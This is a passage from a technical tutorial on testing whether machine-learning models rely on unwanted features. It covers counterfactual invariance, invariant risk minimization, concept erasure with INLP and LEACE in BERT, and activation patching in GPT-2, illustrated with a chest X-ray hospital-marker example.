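images. Only 5% of all images show a pneumonia patient without the mark, so a random sample would have to contain about 50 million to include that many. Swapping the mark needs just 2,995 pairs, because each image is compared with its own copy and differences between patients cancel out.

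The test is also harder when the label is a continuous measure, such as the severity of a disease, than when it has two values. Few patients share exactly the same value, so the tester has to estimate how the output and the feature each vary with the label. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) explains that no test of conditional independence works in general, and traces false alarms in a widely used family of tests to errors in these estimates.

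### Passing while using the feature

By Theorem 3.2, an invariant model must satisfy the independence condition, but a model that satisfies it may not be invariant. Veitch and colleagues give two reasons. First, independence constrains only the distribution of outputs, so the output for an individual input could still change with the feature. Second, the data may lack some values of the feature, or the causal graph may omit a common cause of the feature and the input.

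Fawkes and Evans show why we cannot solve the first problem from the data, even when the feature and the decision are both binary. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients get the diagnosis whether or not their images have the mark. This would be true if nobody's diagnosis depended on the mark, but also if 20% got the diagnosis only with the mark and another 20% only without it. In the second case, adding or removing the mark would change 40% of diagnoses.

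Repeating the comparison within subgroups, such as men and women, can reveal some of these opposite effects, but only for subgroups that the tester has recorded and thought to examine.

Model D instead passes because its responses to S and P cancel out. Anthis and Veitch rule out such cases by assuming that causal effects never cancel exactly. Under this and their other assumptions, the matching condition is sufficient as well as necessary.

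That assumption is reasonable for a natural process, but less so for a model trained to pass the test. Silva describes an analyst who wants a prediction to be independent of a protected attribute $A$, in data where $X=A+\epsilon$. The analyst can use $X-A$ as the prediction, because the direct effect of $A$ cancels its effect through $X$. The prediction is independent of $A$ by design, even though its formula contains $A$.

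The condition is also necessary only if the assumed causal graph is correct. Suppose the hospital with the mark treats more severe cases, so sign R appears in 90% of its pneumonia patients and 70% of those elsewhere. Model A's mean scores among pneumonia patients would then be 0.9 and 0.7, and it would violate the condition even though it ignores the hospital. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method is too strict when a common cause links the feature to parts of the input that the feature does not affect.

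The condition can still be informative about ordinary models. Veitch and colleagues trained many BERT models with penalties of different strengths. The models that came closer to satisfying the right condition also changed their predictions less when the researchers swapped adjectives.

### The same relationship in every environment

Testing for invariance across environments comes partly from research on finding causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that an outcome's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same when other things change. Its method, invariant causal prediction, tries every subset of the variables and keeps those for which the outcome's distribution given the subset is the same in every environment. Variables that appear in all the remaining subsets are probably causes.

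*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) adapted the idea to neural networks. The network learns an internal representation for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. This is meant to restrict the representation to features with a stable relation to the label.

A similar check for a finished model is whether images with the same score are equally likely to show pneumonia in every environment. Model A passes on the original and balanced data, since 80% of images with a score of 1 show pneumonia in both. Model C fails, because 97% of images with a score of 2 show pneumonia in the original data, compared with 80% in the balanced data.

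A model can satisfy conditions of this kind and still use the unwanted feature. Exact invariant risk minimization is hard to compute, so the practical version checks only whether multiplying the model's output by a constant could improve it in any environment. For squared error, it could not if

$$\mathbb E[f(X)^2]=\mathbb E[f(X)\,Y].$$

Kamath and colleagues give a counterexample in which the label and two inputs are each 1 or −1. The first input, $X_1$, matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The second, $X_2$, differs from the label in a fraction $\beta$ of cases, and $\beta$ varies between environments. Their model outputs about $0.956X_1$ when the inputs agree and $0.294X_1$ when they disagree. Both sides of the equation are then about $0.8307-0.6614\beta$, so the condition holds in every environment, and adding environments does not help.

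This model's decisions always follow $X_1$, so it also has the same accuracy in every environment and the same error rate in every group. But its confidence depends heavily on $X_2$. In an environment with $\beta=0.9$, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the best model that uses only $X_1$ and 0.28 for a model trained in the ordinary way. Comparing scores among examples with the same label reveals this dependence. When the label is 1, the mean score is 0.83 if $X_2=1$ and 0.17 if $X_2=-1$.

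The exact condition can also fail when there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, for models that combine features linearly, the number of environments has to exceed the number of features whose link to the label varies. Otherwise, some combination of those features looks stable.

For example, a hospital might leave two traces, each measured as a number with a variance of 1. For pneumonia patients, their means are 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 1 in another. For healthy patients, the means have the opposite sign. Each trace's link to the label differs between the two environments, but the sum of the traces has a mean of 3 for pneumonia patients and −3 for healthy patients in both. A model that uses only this sum is right about 98% of the time in either environment. If both links reversed in a third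 environment, the model would be wrong about 98% of the time.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments and all features elsewhere. It differs from an invariant model on so few training inputs that the number of samples needed to tell them apart could grow exponentially with the number of unstable features. In a sufficiently different environment, it treats nearly every input as a model with no invariance training would.

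### Pathology slides from several hospitals

Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves traces on every slide. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues tested how much these traces affect cancer classifiers built on six pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on images of tissue. Each of their four datasets contained slides from two hospitals.

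They varied the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data while keeping the number of slides fixed. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each hospital supplies only one class. In the running example, it is 0.8 for the mark and pneumonia. At each of five levels of the link, they trained classifiers on the foundation model's features and tested them on slides in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated.

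Accuracy fell as the link became stronger, across models and datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged over the whole range of V, with both classes weighted equally. It covers four of the foundation models and one of the two ways of combining the parts of a slide.

| Foundation model | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4% | 79.1% | 88.8% | 83.8% |
| KEEP | 82.0% | 54.8% | 85.7% | 83.4% |
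| Virchow2 | 88.6% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| Kaiko | 82.8% | 61.6% | 61.7% | 63.0% |

A classifier with a steady accuracy of 65% has the same average as one that falls from 90% to 40%, so the evidence of a shortcut is the decline rather than the average. Part of the decline might have another cause, since a strong link means that the classifier is trained on examples of each disease prepared mostly by one hospital. Carretero and colleagues also tried a standard correction that removes each hospital's typical shift and scale from the features. It lowered the average in 34 of 48 comparisons.

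The study used newly trained classifiers at each level, so it shows how easily classifiers built this way learn to use the hospital, but not whether a particular finished classifier uses it. To check a finished classifier, a tester could run it on the unlinked test slides and compare its errors between hospitals within each class.

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues examined 20 foundation models with data from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all of them. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. This shows that the features contain information about the hospital, but a classifier may not use it. Classifiers' mistakes are stronger evidence that they do. One classifier confidently called clearly malignant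 tissue normal because it came from a hospital the classifier associated with healthy tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) similarly found that errors in identifying cancer types were not random, but attributable to images of other types from the same hospital.

Removing information about the hospital from a model's features does not guarantee better results at a new hospital. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained X-ray models on two collections and tested them on a third. Training the models to remove source information from their features made it harder to predict which collection an image came from, but improved diagnosis only in some cases.

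### Environments that do not vary the feature

All of these checks depend on differences in the data. If the mark matched the diagnosis 90% of the time at each of ten hospital groups, model C would be 85% accurate at all ten, and comparing those accuracies would not show whether it uses the mark. Peters and colleagues describe the extreme case for their own method, in which all environments are identical and the variables follow a joint normal distribution. Every subset of the variables can then pass as a possible set of causes.

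When pooled data are split at random, the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, so the shortcut still works. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* compared pooled splits with tests on unseen hospitals and scanners for ten foundation models. The models were good at detecting whether a slide contained a tumour in both settings. They were clearly less accurate on unseen sources when classifying small patches into several tissue types, a drop that the pooled splits did not show.

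Some combinations of mark and diagnosis may be missing from the data. If every image with the mark shows pneumonia, the data contain no healthy patients with the mark, the group model C always gets wrong. If one hospital marks all of its images and another marks none, comparing marked with unmarked images also compares the hospitals' patients, scanners and staff. The tester then cannot tell whether the model is responding to the mark or to one of these other differences.

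Testing at a new hospital helps only if the feature varies there. At a hospital whose images have neither the mark nor the second trace, model C's score is R, so it is right 80% of the time, like model A. The dependence shows up only at a hospital where healthy patients have the mark too.

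## Erasing the feature from a hidden layer

A tester who can look inside the network can check whether it ignores a feature without finding a hospital where healthy patients have the mark. A hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, often several hundred, which the later layers process further. The tester can edit these numbers to remove information about the feature, run the later layers as usual and check whether the output changes. This requires many inputs labeled with the feature's value, but no edited images or texts, so it suits concepts such as sentiment that are hard to change in the input itself.

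Erasing the feature also reveals more than training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the hidden values, because a probe can find a feature that the later layers ignore.

### The inference and its premises

Suppose that the tester erases the mark from a layer and the output stays the same. To conclude that the later layers do not use the mark, the tester has to assume four things:

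1. The layer no longer contains the mark in any form that the later layers can use.
2. The later layers cannot get it from anywhere else, such as a connection that skips the edited layer.
3. The erasure has no side effects that cancel the effect of losing the mark.
4. The test inputs include the contexts in which the mark matters, and the tester compares outputs, not just accuracy.

If the output changes, the tester can attribute the change to the mark only if the erasure removed nothing else that the later layers use. Whether or not the output changes, the test does not cover the earlier layers, which may have already used the mark.

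### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Run the model on labelled inputs and record the hidden values at one layer.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the feature from them. If it does no better than guessing the most common value, there is nothing for a linear method to erase.
3. Fit an eraser, a function that edits the hidden values until such probes fail.
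4. Run the model on test inputs, apply the eraser at that layer and pass the result to the unchanged later layers.
5. Compare the outputs with the original ones.
6. Repeat the comparison with two controls, described below.

The result depends heavily on the eraser. Let $h$ be the vector of hidden values. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the feature and then removes the directions that the classifier relies on. For a classifier with a single weight vector $w$, the edit is

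$$h\;\leftarrow\;h-\frac{w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

after which $w^\top h=0$ for every input. A new classifier may still find the feature in other directions, so INLP repeats these steps until no linear classifier does noticeably better than guessing. This can take dozens of rounds, and each one deletes more of the layer.

Mean projection needs only one round and no classifier. For each value $i$ of the feature, it computes the direction

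$$w_i=u_i-u_{-i},$$

where $u_i$ is the average of $h$ over inputs with that value and $u_{-i}$ is the average over all other inputs. It then removes all these directions at once.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a feature is linearly erased from $h$, meaning no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess, if and only if the average of $h$ is the same for every value of the feature. Equal averages are sufficient because, for any convex loss, replacing each $h$ with the average for its feature value never raises a linear classifier's average loss. If those averages are equal, the classifier then gives the same output for every input, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

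Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit that does so while moving the hidden values as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}QW(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of $h$. The matrix $W$ rescales the layer so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, $Q$ picks out the directions that correlate with the feature, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. If the feature is binary and the layer records it exactly, the formula reduces to

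$$r(h)=h-\big(\mathbb E[h\mid S=1]-\mathbb E[h\mid S=0]\big)\big(S-\mathbb E[S]\big).$$

Every hidden unit thus shifts in proportion to the difference between its averages for marked and unmarked images.

### Random directions and returned labels

Almost any damage to a layer makes a network perform worse, so Elazar and colleagues remove the same number of randomly chosen directions as a control. If this lowers performance as much as erasing the feature does, the test provides no evidence that the model uses the feature.

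The eraser may also remove other information that correlates with the feature. The second control checks for this by attaching the feature's correct labels to the erased hidden values and retraining the final step of the model. If performance recovers, the loss of the feature is enough to explain the damage. Otherwise, the eraser removed other information too.

### Grammar in BERT

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words by erasing one property at a time from its last hidden layer. Each hidden layer has 768 values. Before any intervention, BERT predicted words correctly 94% of the time when they were visible in the input. The table shows its accuracy after each intervention.

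| Erased property | Directions removed | Property erased | Random directions removed | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

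They conclude that BERT uses the first four properties for word prediction, but not phrase boundaries, at least at this layer. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, so the layer contained information about phrase boundaries that BERT did not need to predict words.

The evidence for grammatical role is weak. INLP removed 738 directions from a layer with 768 values, and removing as many at random did nearly the same damage. Returning the labels did not fully repair it either. (Accuracy can exceed 94% in the last column because the labels help by themselves. Adding them to the intact layer raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.)

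Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests with all three erasers. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy after erasing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Erased property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
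| Grammatical role | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than erasure with INLP, so those tests fail the control. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions and passed the control every time. Adding the labels back also brought accuracy to almost 97% with either of these two methods.

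The replication supports the conclusion that these properties matter but greatly reduces the apparent size of the effect. BERT lost 85 points when grammatical role was erased with INLP and only 7 with LEACE. Mean projection and LEACE also differ by a factor of two on that property. The figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results in the reruns they did. They could not get the data on phrase boundaries, so they did not retest the finding that BERT does not use those boundaries.

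The choice of eraser can also change which layer seems important. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, the damage was greatest at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP.

### Why model A fails

Suppose that a hidden layer has one unit for each of R, S, P and C, and that the later layers compute the score of one of the five test models. On average, R is 0.48 higher in marked images than in unmarked ones, so LEACE replaces it with

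$$R'=R-0.48\,(S-0.5)$$

Model A's score is R, so it falls by 0.24 on every marked image and rises by 0.24 on every unmarked one, although model A never uses S. If the hospital diagnoses pneumonia at a score of 1 or more, it no longer diagnoses any patient with both the sign and the mark, and model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 45%.

The other erasers are no better. Mean projection changes model A's score by 0.27 on average. INLP first removes the direction of S and P. R still predicts the mark in 74% of images after that, so INLP removes R too, which leaves model A with the same score for everyone.

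Neither control reveals the mistake. In a layer with hundreds of units, removing one random direction would barely affect R. Giving S back lets the retrained step recover R by computing $R'+0.48(S-0.5)$, so performance recovers fully.

A better eraser cannot solve this problem. If a layer contains no information about the mark and the later layers have no other source of it, the output must be statistically independent of the mark. Model A's output is statistically dependent on the mark, so any complete erasure must change it. When the later layers are linear, LEACE leaves the score unchanged exactly when the score is uncorrelated with the feature, which the tester could check without examining the network's internals.

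This also weakens the BERT results. A word largely determines its own part of speech, so erasing the part of speech must also erase some of the word's identity. When BERT had to predict hidden words from their context, erasing coarse part of speech lowered its accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Elazar and colleagues infer that part of speech matters more for classes with few words. But accuracy may also drop more for these classes because knowing the part of speech nearly identifies the word.

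A partial remedy is to erase the feature only among inputs with the same label. He, Li and colleagues (2026) developed TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE that does this, to protect privacy when hospitals share hidden values instead of images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, their paper, proves that if the label and the feature are associated, no edit that preserves a linear signal of the label can make the averages equal both overall and within each label.

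The paper's medical example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. A collapsed lung is present in 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without one. After ordinary LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers for collapsed lungs had lost under LEACE.

The table shows how much each eraser changes the scores of the five test models, as a mean absolute change.

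| Model | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| A: R | 0.24 | 0 |
| B: R, but S when C is present | 0.24 | 0.0004 |
| C: R + P | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| D: R + S − P | 0.24 | 0 |
| E: R + max(S, P) | 0.74 | 0.38 |

LEACE cannot distinguish models A, B and D. Model A passes under TC-LEACE because R is unrelated to the mark among patients with the same diagnosis. If the hospital with the mark treated more severe cases, TC-LEACE would shift R again. Both methods remove P along with S, so they detect model C's use of the proxy. However, model D passes under TC-LEACE because S and P still cancel.

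### Nonlinear traces

A linear eraser can also miss a dependence completely. Suppose two hidden units, $u$ and $v$, are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and they agree exactly when the image has the mark. The average of each unit is then zero with or without the mark. A linear probe does no better than chance and LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer can recover the mark from the product $uv$.

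LEACE can even create such traces. In the running example, $R'$ is 0.76 or −0.24 on marked images and 1.24 or 0.24 on unmarked ones. The averages are equal, as intended, but these four values reveal the mark perfectly, whereas R alone predicted it only 74% of the time. A nonlinear probe that finds the feature after LEACE may therefore be detecting a trace that LEACE created. The original unit never takes values such as 1.24, so the later layers receive inputs that don't occur in the unedited model. This risk is smaller when the tester replaces hidden values with those from another run.

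Nonlinear traces are common in practice. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased gender, safety and sycophancy from the middle layers of 13 language models. After erasure with LEACE, a new nonlinear probe still beat guessing by about 18 points on average. The margin varied widely, and linear erasure was enough for sycophancy.

### Nonlinear erasers

Several recent methods try to remove these traces. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) matches the whole distribution of hidden values between groups. The concept becomes harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that the best earlier methods tested on BERT left nonlinear probes 8 to 14 points above chance. The paper's method, Obliviator, repeatedly reduces a measure of nonlinear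 dependence between the hidden values and the concept, and it brought the probes close to chance.

However, Obliviator is hard to use for amnesic probing. Avitan and colleagues point out that its output may have a different number of dimensions from the original layer, so it may not fit the later layers. Their method, MANCE, keeps the number of dimensions the same. It trains a nonlinear probe, moves each hidden vector to weaken the probe's prediction, and retrains the probe every eight rounds. It moves the vectors only in directions in which similar real vectors differ, to avoid damaging other information.

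The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and a second linear step. When Avitan and colleagues limited the loss of accuracy on another concept to 1 point, MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 33 of 39 cases, and the probe scored 1.6 points above guessing on average. With a limit of 10 points, it stayed within the limit in all 39 cases, and the probe did not measurably beat guessing. These results cover only one type of probe, a small network with 128 hidden units, so the later layers of a large model might still be able to recover the concept.

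Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, come closer to a guarantee. They train an encoder whose output should be independent of the concept, and a decoder that rebuilds the original hidden values from that output plus the concept's value. They prove that if the independence and the reconstruction are both perfect, the encoder has removed the concept and kept everything else. A tester could use the decoder to rebuild the hidden values for every input with the concept set to the same value, then put them back into the original layer.

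The proof assumes that everything else in the layer is independent of the concept. This assumption fails in the running example because R correlates with S. An eraser that preserves R leaves some information about the mark, so removing all of that information has to damage R. More complete erasure therefore makes the test less likely to miss a dependence, but it does not help with model A.

The side effects can also be large enough to mislead a tester. Simai and colleagues compared erasers on BERT's hidden values for short biographies. When gender could be predicted only at about chance, a new classifier could still predict a person's profession with 74% accuracy after their method, but only 56% after the version of Obliviator that, like theirs, uses no profession labels. At least 18 points of the accuracy lost with Obliviator were therefore avoidable, and a tester might have mistaken that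 loss for reliance on gender.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can keep every nonlinear reader from recovering a concept without also destroying other information, because a network could in principle store the concept in encrypted form. They also note that networks seem to store many features as linear directions, so linear erasure may often be enough.

### Earlier layers and other routes

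Erasing a feature from a hidden layer, even perfectly, does not undo what earlier layers have already computed from it. Suppose an early layer of model B computes the score and stores it in one unit, and the tester uses LEACE to erase S from the next layer. This changes model B's score by 0.2405 and model A's by 0.24, so the size of the change hardly depends on whether the mark affected the score.

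BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but no longer need them by the last layer. Erasing them from the last layer did no harm, but erasing them from the middle layers lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting masked words, though only slightly when the erased boundary was the start of a phrase.

The later layers can also recover what the tester erased. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the input words were visible, these probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form or reached the later layers from other words in the sentence.

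Information from two routes can reveal a feature that neither route reveals alone. He and colleagues give the example of two independent fair coins, $W$ and $Z$, and a layer that records only whether they differ. The layer alone contains no information about $Z$, but a later layer that receives $W$ by another route can compute $Z$ exactly. For reasons like these, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that unchanged performance after an erasure does not show that the model ignores the information.

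One response is to erase the feature from every layer. Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE to the first layer, pass the edited values to the second, fit a new eraser there, and repeat this through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the original network could fail, because each edit changes the next layer's values.

Belrose and colleagues used this method to remove part of speech from language models that predict the next piece of text. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions from every layer left it at 0.69. With SAL, an older erasure method that doesn't account for correlations between hidden units, the error rose to 3.24. The researchers attribute the larger increase to SAL's side effects and call for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

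## Tracing the feature's effect through hidden units

Erasing the mark from a hidden layer changes model A's score even though model A ignores the mark, because the eraser also shifts R, the true sign of disease. The tester can avoid this by taking the replacement values from a second run of the same network on the other half of a counterfactual pair, which is the same patient's X-ray as it would look from the other hospital. R has the same value in both runs, so copying R changes nothing, and model A passes.

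This method, called activation patching, requires access to the network's internals. It also requires edited images or texts, which erasure does not, but it can show which hidden units carry the feature's effect to the output.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Activation patching measures quantities from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, called a mediator. In a standard example, a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In a neural network, a mediator is a hidden unit or group of units through which an input affects the output.

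Let $x$ be an image from the hospital that uses the mark, and let $x'$ be the same image switched to the other hospital. Write $M(x)$ for the mediator's value on $x$, and $Y(x,m)$ for the output on $x$ when the tester sets the mediator to $m$. Switching the hospital then has three effects:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect}&=Y(x',M(x'))-Y(x,M(x))\\
\text{indirect effect}&=Y(x,M(x'))-Y(x,M(x))\\
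\text{direct effect}&=Y(x',M(x))-Y(x,M(x))
\end{aligned}$$

The indirect effect comes from changing only the mediator, and the direct effect from changing everything except the mediator. The tester measures them as follows:

1. Run the network on $x$ and on $x'$, and record the outputs and the mediator's values. The difference between the outputs is the total effect.
2. Run the network on $x$ again, but overwrite the mediator with $M(x')$ and let the later layers continue as usual. The change in output is the indirect effect.
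3. Run the network on $x'$ and overwrite the mediator with $M(x)$. Comparing the result with the original output on $x$ gives the direct effect.

A tester can run a network on both inputs and with any mixture of hidden values, and so can compute all three effects exactly for each pair of inputs. A drug trial can only estimate average effects, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

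The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study the remainder, called the interaction:

$$\text{interaction}=\text{total}-\text{direct}-\text{indirect}$$

The interaction measures how much the mediator's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. A tester can also patch in the opposite direction, by running the network on $x'$ and restoring the mediator's old value. This reverses the indirect effect plus the interaction, so the two directions can give different results for the same unit.

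### Gender in GPT-2

In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) credit this work with popularizing causal scores for neurons and for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words.

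Vig and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that". They divided the probability that the next word is "he" by the probability that it is "she". Then they replaced "nurse" with "man" and measured the ratio again. A longer version of the paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), gives the figures for this prompt.

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
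|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

They define the total effect as the relative change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure an indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in GPT-2's input but set one neuron or attention head to the value it had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the input to "man" but held that component at its value for "nurse".

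Vig and colleagues found that much of the effect passed through a small part of the network. Some components amplified one another's effects, while others worked fairly independently. The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the network is nonlinear. Larger models showed larger total effects. The same patterns appeared in two other models that predict the next word and, to a lesser extent, in three that predict masked words.

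A large total effect in this experiment does not prove bias. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" should still prefer "he" after "man". If its ratio for "man" were also 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. Replacing "nurse" with "man" also removes the profession from the sentence. The experiment is therefore more useful for locating where GPT-2 processes gender than for testing whether GPT-2 ignores it.

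### Patching a whole layer

Suppose that the later layers compute the output from one hidden layer and nothing else. We can then write the network as $f(x)=g(\ell(x))$, where $\ell(x)$ is the layer's values. Patching the whole layer replaces $\ell(x)$ with $\ell(x')$, so the output becomes

$$g(\ell(x'))=f(x').$$

This is exactly the output on the swapped input, so the indirect effect through the layer equals the total effect.

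If a tester patches the whole layer and sees no change, they have therefore learned no more than they would have by swapping the hospital in the input. The test can still miss a rare dependence like model B's, model D still passes, and mistakes in the edited images affect the result in the same way.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) states the conditions under which this identity holds for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer must read only the layer before it, the two texts must have the same length with matching positions, and the tester must patch every position.

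Patching only some of the positions can produce an effect smaller or larger than the total effect. When the language model Pythia-410m processed film reviews, patching the hidden values of two words changed the output by about 120% of the total effect.

### Patching one unit at a time

Patching is more informative than swapping when the tester patches parts of a layer. Suppose a layer has one unit for each of R, S, P and C, and the later layers compute the score of one of the five test models. The units for S and P are both 1 in the original run, on an image from the hospital with the mark, and both 0 in the run for the other hospital. The table shows how the score changes when the tester copies these zeros into the original run.

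| Model | Patch S unit | Patch P unit | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: R, but S when C is present (images with C) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C: R + P | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D: R + S − P | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| E: R + max(S, P) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The tester could get the same numbers by swapping S and P separately in the input, but would first have to know that the hospital leaves two traces and be able to edit each one alone. Patching needs only one edit, which switches the whole hospital, because the tester can separate the traces inside the network. In model C, patching shows that the hospital's effect passes through P.

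Patching also reveals the cancellation in model D. Switching the hospital leaves the score unchanged, but patching each unit separately changes it. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the claim being tested is functional independence or counterfactual invariance.

Model E shows the opposite error. Its score stays the same as long as either trace is 1, so patching one unit at a time suggests that neither matters. Patching in the other direction reveals the dependence, because raising either unit from 0 to 1 in an image from the other hospital raises the score by 1.

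Patching in both directions does not always reveal an effect. Suppose three hidden units each encode the hospital, and the model takes a majority vote among them. Changing one unit never changes the vote, whether the tester starts with three ones or three zeros. The tester has to patch two units at once to see an effect.

Patching doesn't make model B easier to detect, because patching S or P has no effect in images without a pacemaker. The tester still needs a pair of images that shows a pacemaker.

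### Interactions and the number of runs

Because S and P are always 0 or 1, we can rewrite model E's score as

$$R+\max(S,P)=R+1-(1-S)(1-P).$$

The last term is zero whenever at least one of the two units is 1. Starting from the hospital with the mark and patching one unit at a time always leaves at least one unit at 1. These experiments therefore cannot distinguish model E from the score R + 1, which ignores the hospital.

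Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse this problem more generally, including cases where one component feeds into another. They consider the class of polynomials of degree three or less that could relate the output to the components. If the connections between components are linear, patching one component at a time misses 30.0% of the dimensions of this class with two components and 71.4% with five.

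Trained networks are less extreme. In 185 runs on three language models, patching one component at a time could in principle distinguish every pair of these cubic hypotheses. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that the researchers predicted from the connection had more than ten times the mean-square effect when they patched both components together than when they patched only one.

Patching components in combination quickly requires many runs. The table shows how many a tester needs for each counterfactual pair of inputs, using the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small as an example.

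| Components patched together | Runs for $n$ components | Runs for 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| One | $n$ | 144 |
| Two | $n(n-1)/2$ | 10,296 |
| Three | $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ | 487,344 |
| Every combination | $2^n$ | about $2\times10^{43}$ |

With 1,000 counterfactual pairs of inputs, testing the 144 heads one at a time takes 144,000 runs, and testing them two at a time takes about 10.3 million. There are many more neurons than heads, and a single layer with 3,072 neurons has about 4.7 million pairs of neurons.

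Whether interactions matter in practice depends on the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several language models by their effects in each direction of patching. Without interactions, the two rankings would be the same. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between them was 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and 0.603 on a set of gender prompts.

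The correlation fell to 0.509 on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. The replacement prompts for this task differed more from the originals. In the next larger version of GPT-2, the correlation was only 0.15.

Their explanation is a bound on the interaction for smooth networks:

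$$|\text{interaction}|\le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\kappa$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how far the swap moves the mediator's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the mediator, and $\kappa$ is the greatest curvature of the later layers between the states involved. Interactions therefore tend to be small when the two inputs are nearly alike, which is another reason to change as little as possible besides the feature when making a counterfactual pair.

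A tester can measure the interaction between two particular components with four runs: changing neither, only the first, only the second, and both. Kadu and colleagues did this for two connected heads in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the effect of a fixed change to the later one by only 2.62% of its typical size. A replication on 24 new prompts also found a small change, but Kadu and colleagues call that result exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

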